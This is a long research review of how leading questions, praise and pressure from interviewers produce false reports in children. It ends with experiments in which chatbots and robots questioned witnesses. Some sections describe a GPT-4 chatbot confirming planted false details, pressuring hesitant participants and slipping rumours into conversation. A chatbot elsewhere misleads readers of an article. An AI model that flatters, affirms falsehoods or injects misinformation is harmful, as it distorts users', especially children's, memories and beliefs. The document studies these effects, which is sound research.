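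Repeating a suggestion across several conversations wears down children's resistance and can also lead them to infer things nobody suggested. In another study by Bruck, Ceci and colleagues, a paediatrician examined and vaccinated children aged four and five while a research assistant looked on. About a year later, interviewers told some of the children, in three separate interviews, that the assistant had given the injection. In a fourth interview, according to Lyon, between 30% and 40% of these children said she had. Similar numbers said she had also done the check-up, which nobody had suggested. These children seem to have inferred that if she gave injections, she did the rest of a doctor's job too. No child in the control group made that mistake.

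### Questions from an interviewer with the wrong idea

The interviewers in these experiments followed a script, but in ordinary life people usually ask leading questions because they already think they know the answer. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists described a study in which two actors dressed as park rangers visited a preschool class and one knocked a cake to the floor. Two weeks later, interviewers asked the children what had happened. They had instructions to avoid leading questions, yet 30% of their questions were leading, and half of those were misleading. Interviewers who had received false information beforehand asked four to five times as many misleading questions as the others. The children agreed with 41% of the misleading questions.

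In a similar experiment, an interviewer read a one-page report about a touching game before questioning preschoolers who had played it a month earlier. She had to begin with an open prompt but could then use whatever methods she thought would produce an accurate account. No child said anything false when the report was correct, but when it contained errors, 34% of the three- and four-year-olds and 18% of the five- and six-year-olds confirmed at least one event that had not happened. Some denied it at first but gave way as she persisted.

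An interviewer's opinion can also change what a child thinks an event meant, even if the child remembers the event correctly. Alison Clarke-Stewart and colleagues had five- and six-year-olds watch a man called Chester, who either cleaned some dolls or played with them roughly. Interviewers then suggested that he had been working or that he had been misbehaving. When the suggestion contradicted what the children had seen, 90% of them answered questions about its meaning as the interviewer had suggested, for example by saying that he was "just being bad". Only 20% made errors about his physical actions that fit the suggestion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the interviewers had suggested the interpretation but not those particular physical details.

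### Age

Preschoolers are usually the most suggestible. Leichtman and Ceci cite a 1993 review in which 83% of studies comparing preschoolers with older children found larger effects in the preschoolers. Younger children are worse at telling where a memory came from and more inclined to trust an adult's version over their own. Some very young children also tend to answer yes to any yes/no question, although researchers disagree about how common this is and when it fades.

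The size of the age difference in suggestibility depends on how children are questioned. In the Mr. Science study, eight-year-olds were as suggestible as three-year-olds when they answered open prompts, but far less suggestible when they had to answer direct questions or sort out the sources of what they remembered. A study that used only open prompts would have missed this difference.

Older children and adults can be more prone to error than young children when a false detail fits the meaning of what they experienced. Otgaar and colleagues describe a theory in which thinking of one idea activates related ideas. For example, a witness who remembers a robber may also think of a gun and later remember seeing one, although the robber carried a knife. Adults have more of these associations and make them more automatically. The effect is clearest with lists of related words. After hearing "bed",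 "rest" and "tired", adults are more likely than young children to remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. Suggestions that follow naturally from an event can have the same effect.

People who become suspicious of leading questions can reject true suggestions as well as false ones. In a 1986 experiment by Gail Goodman and Rebecca Reed, adults resisted misleading questions better than three-year-olds did, but they also rejected more leading questions whose implied answers were true. Some adults may have noticed that the interviewer was trying to trick them and started saying no to everything. A 12-year-old who distrusts a chatbot's guesses might likewise deny something that really happened.

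### Belief without memory

Experiments with children rarely separate those who believed a false event from those who seemed to remember it. Studies with adults do this better, because adults can describe their own recollections. In these studies, a researcher describes several events from a participant's childhood, one of them invented, and claims to have heard about them all from the family. Otgaar and colleagues point out that research teams scored participants' accounts differently, which made their success rates hard to compare.

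In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues therefore rescored the reports of 423 people from eight such studies using a single method. They classified 30.4% as false memories. Another 23% of participants accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not seem to remember it. The rate of false memories rose to almost half where the original researchers had included personal details in the suggestion and asked participants to imagine the event, without showing them a doctored photograph.

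Counting only false memories would have missed more than two-fifths of the people whom the suggestion influenced, while counting everybody who accepted the event would have overstated the number of false memories by about three-quarters. The 30.4% is about twice the 15% that Brewin and Andrews reached with their stricter definition of a full memory. None of these figures transfers directly to children, and the procedure relies on a parent's authority, which a chatbot does not have. But a belief can cause trouble even without a memory. A girl might stop sitting next to Leo on the bus because she believes he took her hat, even if she can't picture him taking it.

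### Do laboratory rates apply to real interviews?

Lyon accepts that these experiments produced false reports, including detailed ones about unpleasant events. He objects that they show what interviewers can make children say, but not how often children say such things in practice. He argues that Ceci and Bruck based their picture of ordinary interviews largely on transcripts that defence lawyers had sent them and on day-care cases with many supposed victims. About 85% of American prosecutions for child sexual abuse involved a single child, so interviewers could not pressure the child with other victims' statements.

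Lyon also argues that the experimenters used the word "leading" too loosely. Ceci and Bruck applied it to questions such as "Did anything scary happen at naptime?", which forensic interviewers would now call option-posing. The Sam Stone questions went much further, since a child asked whether Sam had ripped the book with his hands or with scissors had no easy way to say that he had not ripped it. This difference affected preschoolers' answers in an early twentieth-century study that Lyon cites. They wrongly accepted that there was a cabinet almost ten times as often when asked whether its door was open as when asked whether there was one.

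Records of real interviews support part of his case. In one set of 42 interviews, interviewers told the child only three times that someone else had reported the abuse. Michael Lamb and colleagues examined several other sets and found that roughly a tenth of interviewers' questions and comments were suggestive. That was still five to ten in an average interview, counting questions that assumed something the child had not said. The Sam Stone interviewers asked four to eight such questions at each of their last three meetings. Real interviewers may have asked theirs about minor matters, such as where the child lived, and the records do not show how many concerned the abuse itself. So the experiment was more extreme in aiming every question at one falsehood than in the number of questions.

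Lyon's other main argument is that most abused children know the abuser, and many feel loyalty, fear or embarrassment that should make them reluctant to accuse him falsely. The preschoolers had no such reason to protect Sam Stone. This is a good reason not to apply the 72% figure to allegations against a father. It is much less reassuring about chatbots, because a child who tells one about a lost hat or an annoying classmate has little to lose by agreeing with it.

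Laboratory samples have also contained mostly white, middle-class children. Eisen, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Interviewer Support on Maltreated and At-Risk Children's Memory and Suggestibility*, questioned 71 children aged 3 to 12 at the end of maltreatment investigations. Most were African American and from poor families. The preschoolers again recalled less than the older children and made more errors on misleading questions, so the usual age pattern is not limited to children from better-off families. However, the questions were about a beanbag game the children had played half an hour earlier, and the answers had no effect on their cases.

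In *The Suggestibility of Children* (2000), Ceci and the legal scholar Richard Friedman replied to Lyon that young children are significantly suggestible and that interviewers use suggestive methods often enough to create a real danger of false reports. They also argued that even a fairly small chance of a false allegation matters in a criminal trial, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Lyon had warned that too much caution leaves abuse undiscovered. They therefore disagree partly about which mistake is worse, which memory experiments can't settle.

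An experiment that Lyon discusses shows that the reliability of a child's "yes" also depends on how common the event is. Karen Saywitz and colleagues questioned 72 girls aged five and seven after a medical check-up, which for half of them included a genital examination. When an interviewer asked an open question, only 8 of the 36 girls who had had the examination mentioned vaginal touch, and none of the others did. When she asked directly, pointing to a doll, 31 of the 36 said yes, but so did one of the 35 other girls who answered. At those rates, if half of 1,000 girls had been touched, direct questions would produce about 431 true reports and 14 false ones. If only 20 had been touched, they would produce about 17 true reports and 28 false ones. An investigator usually has some reason to suspect the event she asks about, but a chatbot guessing at the cause of a child's bad day usually has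 none. Its questions are therefore closer to the second case, where false reports can outnumber true ones even if very few children give a false yes.

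## Experiments on praise, agreement and pressure from an interviewer

The Sam Stone and mousetrap experiments mainly varied what an interviewer asked. Interviewers also influence children by praising, doubting or repeating their answers. An interviewer who approves of whatever a child says is the closest human parallel to a sycophantic chatbot. The most useful experiments here keep the questions the same and change only how the interviewer responds to the answers.

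### Rewarding the answers an interviewer wants

*More than suggestion*, the 1998 experiment that used techniques from the McMartin interviews, asked preschool children about a visitor to their classroom. Thirty children who heard only suggestive questions falsely accused the visitor 17% of the time. Another 36, whose interviewer also used the McMartin techniques, did so 58% of the time. These techniques were used together and included rewarding accusations and telling children what other witnesses had said, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from praise.

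In *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims*, Garven, Wood and colleagues (2000) looked more closely at those two techniques in interviews with 120 children aged five to seven. Reinforcement roughly tripled the rate of false accusations against a classroom visitor. It had an even larger effect on answers about fantastic events, such as a helicopter ride away from school.

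Billings and colleagues (2007) tested whether reinforcement would also lead children to incriminate themselves. They questioned 99 children from kindergarten to third grade about the staged theft of a toy and rewarded half of them for answers that made them look guilty. The rewards led more children to incriminate themselves within four minutes. The table gives the rates of false claims in both experiments.

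| False claim | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor did something wrong | 12% | 35% |
| Something fantastic happened | 5% | 52% |
| The child had guilty knowledge of the theft | 36% | 52% |
| The child saw the theft | 25% | 43% |

Reinforcement therefore added 16 to 47 percentage points to the effect of the questions alone. It had less effect on confessions. Only 12% of the children in the theft experiment said they had taken part, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. Praise may have less effect when the answer would get the child into trouble, but with about a dozen confessions, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

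The jump in fantastic claims from 5% to 52% within one interview suggests that praise produced compliance more than false memories. A six-year-old knows whether she has left school in a helicopter, and Pezdek and Hodge found that children seldom form false memories of implausible events. But the children repeated their allegations in a second interview, even when the interviewer had stopped rewarding them, so they were not just answering to get more praise. Some may have come to believe what they had said, while others may have stuck to their story to avoid admitting that it was untrue.

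These interviewers rewarded only one kind of answer, whereas a chatbot that agrees with everything would also accept a "no". A chatbot that responded more warmly to some answers than to others would be closer to the experiments. If it answered a story about bullying with several lines of sympathy and "school was fine" with a few flat words, a child who wanted its attention could learn to tell stories about bullying.

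### Telling people that a guess was right

Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, tested whether approval can change memory as well as answers. Adults watched a video and then had to answer questions about it, even when this meant making something up. The interviewer told them that some of their invented answers were correct, and responded to the others by repeating the answer with a neutral "OK". A week later, the participants had false memories of things they had knowingly invented, and confirmatory feedback made these false memories more common.

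This experiment separates agreement from suggestion better than the work with children does. The interviewer demanded an answer, but the participant supplied the false detail. Each participant also heard both kinds of feedback, so the difference cannot be due to more gullible people happening to receive more confirmation. The closest case in the lost-hat example is when the girl invents Leo's crime herself and the chatbot tells her she is right.

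People can come to remember something they knew they had made up, because they can forget that it was a guess, just as they can forget that they only imagined a scene. A person who remembered being unsure would have a clue that her answer was a guess, but hearing "that is the correct answer" replaces her uncertainty with a reason for confidence.

Later experiments extended the finding from single details to whole invented events. When interviewers responded to these inventions with remarks such as "that's right!", participants were more likely to include them in their accounts a week later. The effect persisted even when researchers warned participants, just before they gave those accounts, that the earlier interview had been misleading. A meta-analysis has since confirmed that forced guessing produces false memories. It compared the effects of feedback only qualitatively, but also concluded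 that confirmation makes the problem worse.

Children also hold on to answers they have made up. In *Interviewing child witnesses*, six- and nine-year-olds watched a video and answered 18 questions, six of which asked about things it had not shown. Some children could say "don't know", while others had to give an answer. The two age groups were equally likely to answer those six questions at first, but a week later the nine-year-olds were more likely to repeat what they had invented. This reverses the usual age pattern, perhaps because older children are better at remembering what they said. It also means that parents can't be sure a story is true just because their child tells it consistently.

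That experiment did not test praise. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a project that planned to press children to guess and then examine how the interviewer's feedback affected their memories. But the firm findings on confirmatory feedback come from adults. Children are generally worse at judging where a memory came from, so the effect may be at least as large in them, but this is an inference.

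### Repeating a child's words back to her

Chatbots often restate what a user has said before adding anything. Human interviewers do this too. *The effects of different paraphrasing styles on the quality of reports* (Evans and Roberts, 2009) cites one sample in which they did it about nine times per investigative interview. Restating can show a child that someone is listening, but it can also sound like doubt, as a repeated question does.

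Evans and Roberts had 41 children aged three to six dress up as pirates for a photographer at their day-care centre. Seven to ten days later, an interviewer asked each child about the session, using open prompts such as "Tell me more". With one group, she also turned some of the child's statements into questions, so that "I dressed up" became "You dressed up?" With a second group, she repeated the statement and then asked for more: "You dressed up. Tell me more." About a quarter of these restatements were deliberately wrong, for instance giving the wrong colour for a cape. The third group heard no restatements.

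Neither kind of restatement produced longer or more accurate accounts overall than open prompts alone. But children gave an average of 1.9 accurate details after the interviewer restated their words faithfully and said "Tell me more", compared with 0.3 when the interviewer had turned their words into a question. A child can answer "You dressed up?" with yes or no, and then has little reason to continue.

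The effects on errors were mixed. Children who heard "Tell me more" gave more inaccurate details immediately after a restatement (an average of 0.27, compared with 0.01), probably in part because they said more of everything. But children whose words the interviewer had been turning into questions gave 1.4 inaccurate details per ordinary open prompt, compared with about 0.1 in each of the other groups. They may have taken the questions as a sign that their first account was wrong. Each group had only 13 to 15 children, and the gap in errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it suggests a possible risk but does not establish one.

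A restatement does most harm when it changes what the child said. Evans and Roberts describe an analysis of real abuse interviews in which one child said that a man "touched me in private" and the interviewer replied that he had touched the child "in your privates". Children corrected only a third of such distortions, and the interviewers kept using the uncorrected versions. Suppose the girl on the bus types that Leo was next to her when she last had the hat. If the chatbot replies, "So Leo was next to you when somebody took it," it has added a theft to her account while appearing only to repeat it. She would have to notice the change and correct it to stop the error from spreading.

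### Pressure without praise

Adults can also get false statements from children simply by asking for them, as Hritz and Ceci did in the larger experiment in *Lie for Me*. After each child played Simon Says with an assistant, a second assistant falsely said that the first had broken a phone and torn a drawing, and asked the child to sign a statement saying they had seen this happen. The second assistant said that the damage was probably accidental and that signing would help other children. Most of the children claimed to have seen at least one incident, and 66 of the 171 claimed to have seen both.

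Younger children were much more likely to agree. Compared with 12-year-olds, the odds of making a false claim were about 14 times higher for four-year-olds, 12 times higher for six-year-olds and 5 times higher for eight-year-olds. Odds can exaggerate the differences between groups when most people in every group say yes. If 60% of the 12-year-olds had agreed, odds 14 times higher would mean that about 95% of the four-year-olds had. Resistance grew with age, but these odds are not evidence that 12-year-olds were safe from this kind of request.

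Parents' education also made a large difference. Among children whose mothers had no college degree, 66% signed both false statements, compared with 33% of those whose mothers had a degree and 17% of those whose mothers had continued studying after their degree. Verbal intelligence did not predict who signed once Hritz and Ceci accounted for parents' education. They did not establish why parents' education mattered, but the reason may be that families differ in how they expect children to treat adults. Because many suggestibility experiments have used mostly middle-class children, their results may understate how readily other children go along with an adult.

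Praise may matter less for getting a child to make a false statement than for getting the child to stick to it. Most of the children in Hritz and Ceci's pilot study dropped their accusation a week later, while the children Garven and colleagues had reinforced tended to repeat theirs. The comparison is loose because the events and the children's ages differed between the studies, and the pilot children had also heard that the first interviewer made mistakes.

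Other children can apply pressure too, and conformity experiments offer another way to separate what a child says from what she thinks. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (Sun and Yu, 2016) describes a study in which four-year-olds went along with an incorrect majority 31.5% of the time when they had to answer aloud, but only 9.3% of the time when they could point in private. In another study, children agreed with a group of adults who wrongly identified the longest of several lines. When the same children had to choose the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw, which means much of their earlier agreement was compliance.

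Sun and Yu tested whether children still conform after social pressure has gone. They asked 21 five-year-olds and 20 six-year-olds, with no other children in the room, to rate how attractive 90 faces were. After each rating, they showed the child the rating that a group of other children had supposedly given. Half an hour later, the six-year-olds had raised their ratings by an average of 0.39 points for faces that the group had rated higher, and lowered them by 0.06 for faces that the group had rated lower. The five-year-olds showed no clear shift toward the group.

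Another 37 six-year-olds rated the faces again a day later. Their ratings had risen by 0.22 points where the group's ratings were higher than theirs and fallen by 0.09 points where the group's were lower. That difference was only marginally significant across all faces, but it was clear among faces the children had first rated near the middle of the scale, where ratings are less likely to shift by chance. Sun and Yu interpret this small but lasting change as a change of private opinion. The study does not show that five-year-olds are immune, because the difference between the two ages was only marginal.

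A face has no correct rating, so a child has little reason to resist a different opinion. "Leo is mean" is a similar judgement, so a child might accept it from a chatbot more easily than the claim that he pulled off her hat. But a chatbot is only one source, and children may give it less weight than a group of their peers.

### Warmth toward the child and approval of the answer

Professional guidelines tell interviewers to be supportive because an anxious child has less attention to spare for remembering, and an uncomfortable child often stops cooperating. Even if approval leads children into error, a chatbot doesn't have to be cold to them, because supporting a child is different from approving of a particular answer. An interviewer can smile, use the child's name and listen patiently whether the child answers yes, no or "I don't know".

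This kind of support usually makes children less suggestible. Eisen and colleagues describe Karen Saywitz and colleagues' meta-analysis of 15 studies, whose most robust finding was that children made fewer errors on misleading questions when the interviewer was supportive. Support generally had little effect on what they recalled freely. Suzanne Davis and Bette Bottoms attribute the benefit to children feeling able to contradict a supportive interviewer. On this account, warmth has the opposite effect from reinforcement, which discourages children from saying no by making it the less welcome answer.

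Davis and Bottoms also point out that many of the experiments compared a warm interviewer with one who was deliberately cold and intimidating. The results may therefore reflect the harm intimidation does to children's accuracy more than any benefit from extra warmth. Studies that compared very warm interviewers with moderately warm ones often found no clear difference.

Eisen and colleagues' own experiment with children at the end of maltreatment investigations found that both warm and formal interviewing can lead to errors. Warm interviewers leaned forward, smiled and spoke in an animated way. Formal interviewers were kind but looked at a clipboard instead of the child. The formal style led older children to deny more things that had really happened, while the warm style led younger children to agree falsely with more misleading questions. Most of that increase in false agreement seems to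 have come from a few three- and four-year-olds who tended to say yes to everything. Such children may take even general friendliness as a reason to agree, and asking them a misleading question kindly does not make it safe.

Brubacher, Poole and colleagues (2019) found that children reported an adult's wrongdoing more fully to supportive interviewers when the questions were open. The children invented little, though they invented more in a second supportive interview than in the first.

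The content of a supportive remark also matters. *Truth induction in young maltreated children* found that reassurance mentioning the activity under investigation led to more true disclosures, but it may also have made some children more likely to agree to things that had not happened. Asking children to promise to tell the truth appeared to increase true disclosures without increasing false ones. Unlike the reassurance, the promise gives children no hint about what happened.

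Comforting remarks can change what children say about their own experiences. In *I hardly cried when I got my shot* (Bruck, Ceci and colleagues, 1995), an adult told some children that their vaccination had not hurt much. They later reported less pain and less crying than children who had heard only neutral remarks. Such a remark may be kind, but it is also a claim about what the child felt. "I'm sorry you lost your hat" would comfort the girl on the bus without adding to her story, whereas "that must have hurt" implies that somebody pulled it off her head.

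## Experiments in which chatbots and robots questioned adults

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the first experiment in which a chatbot interviewer both asked misleading questions and automatically confirmed the false answers. The MIT Media Lab team included Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments since the 1970s have shown that misleading information can change what witnesses remember.

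### A chatbot that confirmed false details

Two hundred adults watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without being questioned first. The other 150 first answered 25 yes/no questions about the robbery, five of which contained a false detail. Fifty of them filled in an online survey, and 50 typed their answers to a scripted chatbot that asked the same questions and made no comment. The last 50 used a generative chatbot, running on the language model GPT-4, that asked the same questions and commented on the answers. The researchers introduced both chatbots as AI police chatbots.

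One question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A yes or no answer addresses only the camera, so the false detail about the car goes unchallenged. Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

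When one participant typed "yes", the generative chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct." It repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. It had suggested the detail in one message, then confirmed and elaborated on it in the next, as the chatbot did with the lost hat.

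The memory test included questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", which participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". For questions about the five false details, Chan and colleagues counted any answer above the midpoint as a false memory. They gave the same test a week later to the 194 people who returned.

| Group | Questioning before the test | False memories at first | False memories a week later |
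|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | Misleading questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | The same questions in a chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | The same questions in a chat, with comments on the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of answers. The 50 people in the generative group gave 250 answers about false details, and 91 of those answers were false memories, an average of 1.82 out of five per person. Chan and colleagues sometimes call the 36.4% a share of users, but the MIT Media Lab's summary correctly calls it a share of responses. The share of users with at least one false memory must have been much higher, at least two-thirds, given the average of 1.82 and the standard deviation of 1.24.

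### What each step added

The misleading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories, adding 10.8 percentage points. Asking them in a chat instead of on a form added 5.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The generative chatbot's comments on people's answers added another 9.6 points. This increase was statistically significant, but with only 50 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 19 points. The experiment therefore gives firmer evidence about misleading questions than about the chatbot's comments.

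Agreement may explain only part of the 9.6 points. The comments told participants that they were right, but they also repeated the false detail, added new ones, explained why it mattered and praised the participant, all in fluent prose. Repetition could have had an effect even without approval. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1996 experiment in which people exposed to misinformation about a burglary three times were more likely to accept it than people exposed to it once. To separate agreement from the rest, an experiment would need to compare a chatbot that said only "correct" with one that repeated and elaborated on the detail without saying whether the answer was right.

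Chatbots can also add pictures to what they say. In another MIT Media Lab experiment, 200 adults looked at a set of images and later saw either the same images or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos based on edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited images.

The generative chatbot also pressured people who hesitated. When asked a question that mentioned a robber's tattoo, one participant answered that they were not sure there had been a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to tell people that their answer was "not consistent with what most people said".

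Chan and colleagues' chatbot was more like the McMartin interviewers, who rewarded the answers they wanted, than like a sycophantic chatbot, which would probably have accepted the participant's doubt. Although Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in their results, the study is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that agrees with everything, including denials.

The chatbot also followed instructions that an ordinary product would not have. Such instructions may make little difference for simple agreement. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, an unmodified chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. But that experiment did not involve telling people anything false about an event they had witnessed.

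### A week later

The generative group's rate of false memories barely changed over the week, while the control group's almost doubled. The control group had not answered any misleading questions, but in the first memory test they had answered questions about whether they saw a car, a knife and a tattoo. Those questions may have made the details familiar enough to seem like memories a week later, as the interviewers' questions may have done in the Mr. Science study.

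After a week, the generative group's lead over the control group in false memories had shrunk from 25.6 to 16.4 points but was still significant. Its leads over the survey group (7.6 points) and the scripted chatbot group (8.4 points) were no longer significant. The number of false memories was therefore no longer clear evidence that the chatbot's comments had added to the effect of its questions.

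The comments may have had a more lasting effect on confidence. After a week, the generative group's average confidence in false memories was 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.79 in the scripted chatbot group, a significant difference. However, every false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.79 average must include zeros where there was no false memory. The score therefore partly measures how common false memories were.

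The test also could not distinguish false memory from belief or compliance. If a police chatbot had just told participants that its records mentioned a tattoo, they had a reason to say yes even if they could not picture one. Compliance is less likely a week later, when participants answered a separate survey without a chatbot. But Chan and colleagues did not ask participants where they had learned each detail, or warn them that some of the questions had been misleading.

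### Falsehoods in a friendly discussion

The same laboratory then tested a chatbot that discussed an article instead of conducting an interview. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 adults read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-generated summary of the article, others discussed the article with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The summary or chatbot was either honest or mixed false claims with true ones. All participants then said which of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

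In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people who had used an honest AI. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but the difference was not significant.

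This experiment was better controlled than the 2024 one in one respect, because the comparison with an honest chatbot showed that merely chatting about the article was not the cause. It is still unclear why the discussion misled people more than the summary. Possible reasons are that a conversation takes more effort than reading and that the chatbot could fit its claims to what each person had said. The experiment had only 36 people in each group, the test came soon after the conversation, and the topics had no personal importance to the participants.

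*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post, gives an example of the chatbot introducing a falsehood. After a user mentioned regulation, the chatbot passed on a supposed rumour that security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance, then asked what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. The question is open-ended, but it invites the user to reason from the rumour. A chatbot could do the same to the girl on the bus by saying that Leo is known for taking things and then asking how she feels about sitting next to him.

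### A robot that did not mislead witnesses

An earlier experiment suggested that machines might be safer interviewers than people. In Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, 101 adults watched a slideshow of a crime and then answered questions from either a person or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Some of the interviews introduced false information. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013), the slideshow showed a man pretending to fix a chair and stealing money and a calculator from a drawer. A hidden person operated the robot. The human interviewers used the same script and were told to be as robotic as possible.

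False information from a human interviewer reduced the accuracy of people's recall by 40%, while false information from the robot had no detectable effect. But each comparison involved only about 48 people. The published statistics imply that the robot's misinformation had an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 for the human's, but the robot's true effect could plausibly have been as large as 0.65. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two interviewers is not quite statistically significant.

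If the difference is real, it may be because robots exert less social pressure. Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, analysed interviews from a similar study of children, in which misinformation again impaired memory only when it came from a human. Although the interviewers followed a protocol designed to prevent suggestion, the human asked more questions than the robot, gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement, and brought in more prior knowledge of the event. Chan's generative chatbot had some of the social behaviour the robot lacked, since it praised people and responded to what they said.

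A lack of social pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though. The survey form in Chan's experiment had no face or voice and did not react to answers, yet it doubled the rate of false memories. People also treat a misleading question as information, because they reasonably assume that whoever wrote it knows what happened.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of influence separately in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. Sixty adults played assistant physicians choosing between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each diagnosis pointed to the right illness two-thirds of the time, so each doubles the odds of the illness it points to. A symptom and one agreeing diagnosis should therefore make a person 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1). If the diagnosis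 contradicts the symptom, the odds are even. Any influence a human adviser has beyond this must come from something other than accuracy.

Participants treated advice from AI as about as informative as equally accurate advice from humans, but human advisers also had extra influence that their accuracy did not justify, and AI advisers had significantly less of this influence. The human advantage disappeared in a second experiment, in which the advisers' accuracy varied. The advisers were only labels on a screen, so the results do not show how much social pressure a chatbot exerts when it talks and gives praise. But they suggest that a machine can mislead people who think it is well informed, even without much social pressure.

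That may help explain why the robot and the chatbot had such different effects. Bethel's participants had just played a trivia game with NAO and may have had little reason to think it knew anything about the theft. Chan's chatbot claimed to represent the police and cited records. No experiment has compared the two machines directly, and the studies also used different questions, crimes and follow-up tests.

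The roboticist Bilge Mutlu offered another explanation for Bethel's result, which was that people do not respond to a robot's behavioural cues because robots are unfamiliar. If he is right, people should become easier to mislead as they get used to talking machines. Chan's data do not clearly support this. Participants with more experience of AI in general had more false memories, but those with more experience of chatbots had fewer. How trustworthy they considered the AI made no significant difference.

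In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023) had a social robot give people incorrect information before a memory test. According to Chan and colleagues, 77% of the words that the robot falsely supplied turned up as errors in people's memories, and the robot's influence was comparable to a human's. Remembering words is simpler than remembering a crime, but this result makes it hard to argue that robots are inherently safe interviewers.

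The robot also warned participants that it was unsure of some of its information. A single warning did not reduce false memories. Frequent warnings about specific items made people more cautious overall but did not prevent false memories of those items. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis in which warnings worked better. Warning people after they had seen or heard misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half on average, although in some studies the warning had no effect. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is probably among the weaker kinds of warning, since it does not identify which statement is wrong.

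### Chatbots with no instructions to mislead

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of Chan's experiment. The closest recent study is *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 adults watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then used GPT-4 to write a witness statement. Thirteen used GPT-4 as normal, and the other 15 used a version instructed to ask follow-up questions that weren't leading. For example, if a witness mentioned a vehicle, it could ask what colour the vehicle was but not whether it was red.

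An hour later, both groups answered about 24 of 50 factual questions correctly. With so few people, the true difference could still have been about three questions in either direction. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so both versions could have helped or harmed memory equally.

People who had used ordinary GPT-4 did judge the intruder less favourably, scoring 8.2 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 10.0 in the other group. Zhou and colleagues tested four kinds of judgement and found only this difference. It was barely significant, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it resembles the way interviewers changed children's opinion of Chester and his dolls.

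Some people who used ordinary GPT-4 asked it for details they might have missed in the video. It had not seen the video, so it could only guess or ask questions. A child who asks a chatbot "What else happened?" invites the same kind of guess, even if the chatbot has not asked a leading question.

Talking to a chatbot about an event can also help people remember it. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked adult witnesses a brief series of systematic questions, and those witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person. Recalling an event soon after it happens can strengthen the memory. The harm in Chan's experiment therefore came from the content of the questions and comments, not simply from a machine asking them.

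### From adults to children

Children would probably accept more of the false details in Chan's questions than adults did, since even direct questions easily mislead young children. A false detail is harder to reject when it is hidden in a subordinate clause. To reject the car, a child has to notice that the question assumes there was one, remember that the robbers walked, and correct the questioner about something the question didn't ask.

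The effect of the chatbot's comments is harder to extrapolate to children. Its instructions allowed up to 60 words per reply, and it wrote formal sentences about identifying and apprehending the robbers. A seven-year-old might read "Your answer is correct" and skip the rest, getting the approval without most of the elaboration. Chan's results do not show how much effect approval has by itself. A chatbot that spoke aloud in simple words could affect her more than this one affected adults. Chan and colleagues found no relationship between age and false memories, but all their participants were at least 18.

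The events also differed from those a child would discuss with a chatbot. The adults had seen strangers commit a robbery once, on a silent video, and the false details included minor ones such as the colour of a hoodie. A child knows her classmates and experienced her day first-hand, which should make some suggestions easier to reject, but her feelings about those classmates could make a false explanation more appealing. Chan's participants also answered questions for only 10 to 20 minutes, whereas a child may return to the same chatbot and the same false story for months.

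## Experiments on how far children believe machines

The adults in Chan's experiment formed false memories after a chatbot asked them misleading questions. Children may believe machines more or less than adults do. The most direct test is to have a machine mislead children about something they have seen and then test their memory of it. One research team has done this with a robot, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a chatbot or a voice assistant. Most of the evidence therefore comes from narrower studies, such as those on whom children choose to ask and whether they defer to a machine that contradicts them.

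### A robot that questioned child witnesses

The team behind the robot experiment, at Mississippi State University, had earlier found that false information harmed adults' memories when it came from a person but not when it came from a robot. In 2014 the team won a grant of about $1.2 million from the US National Science Foundation. According to Grantome, the team planned three experiments in which a robot or a person would give misleading information to children aged 8 to 11.

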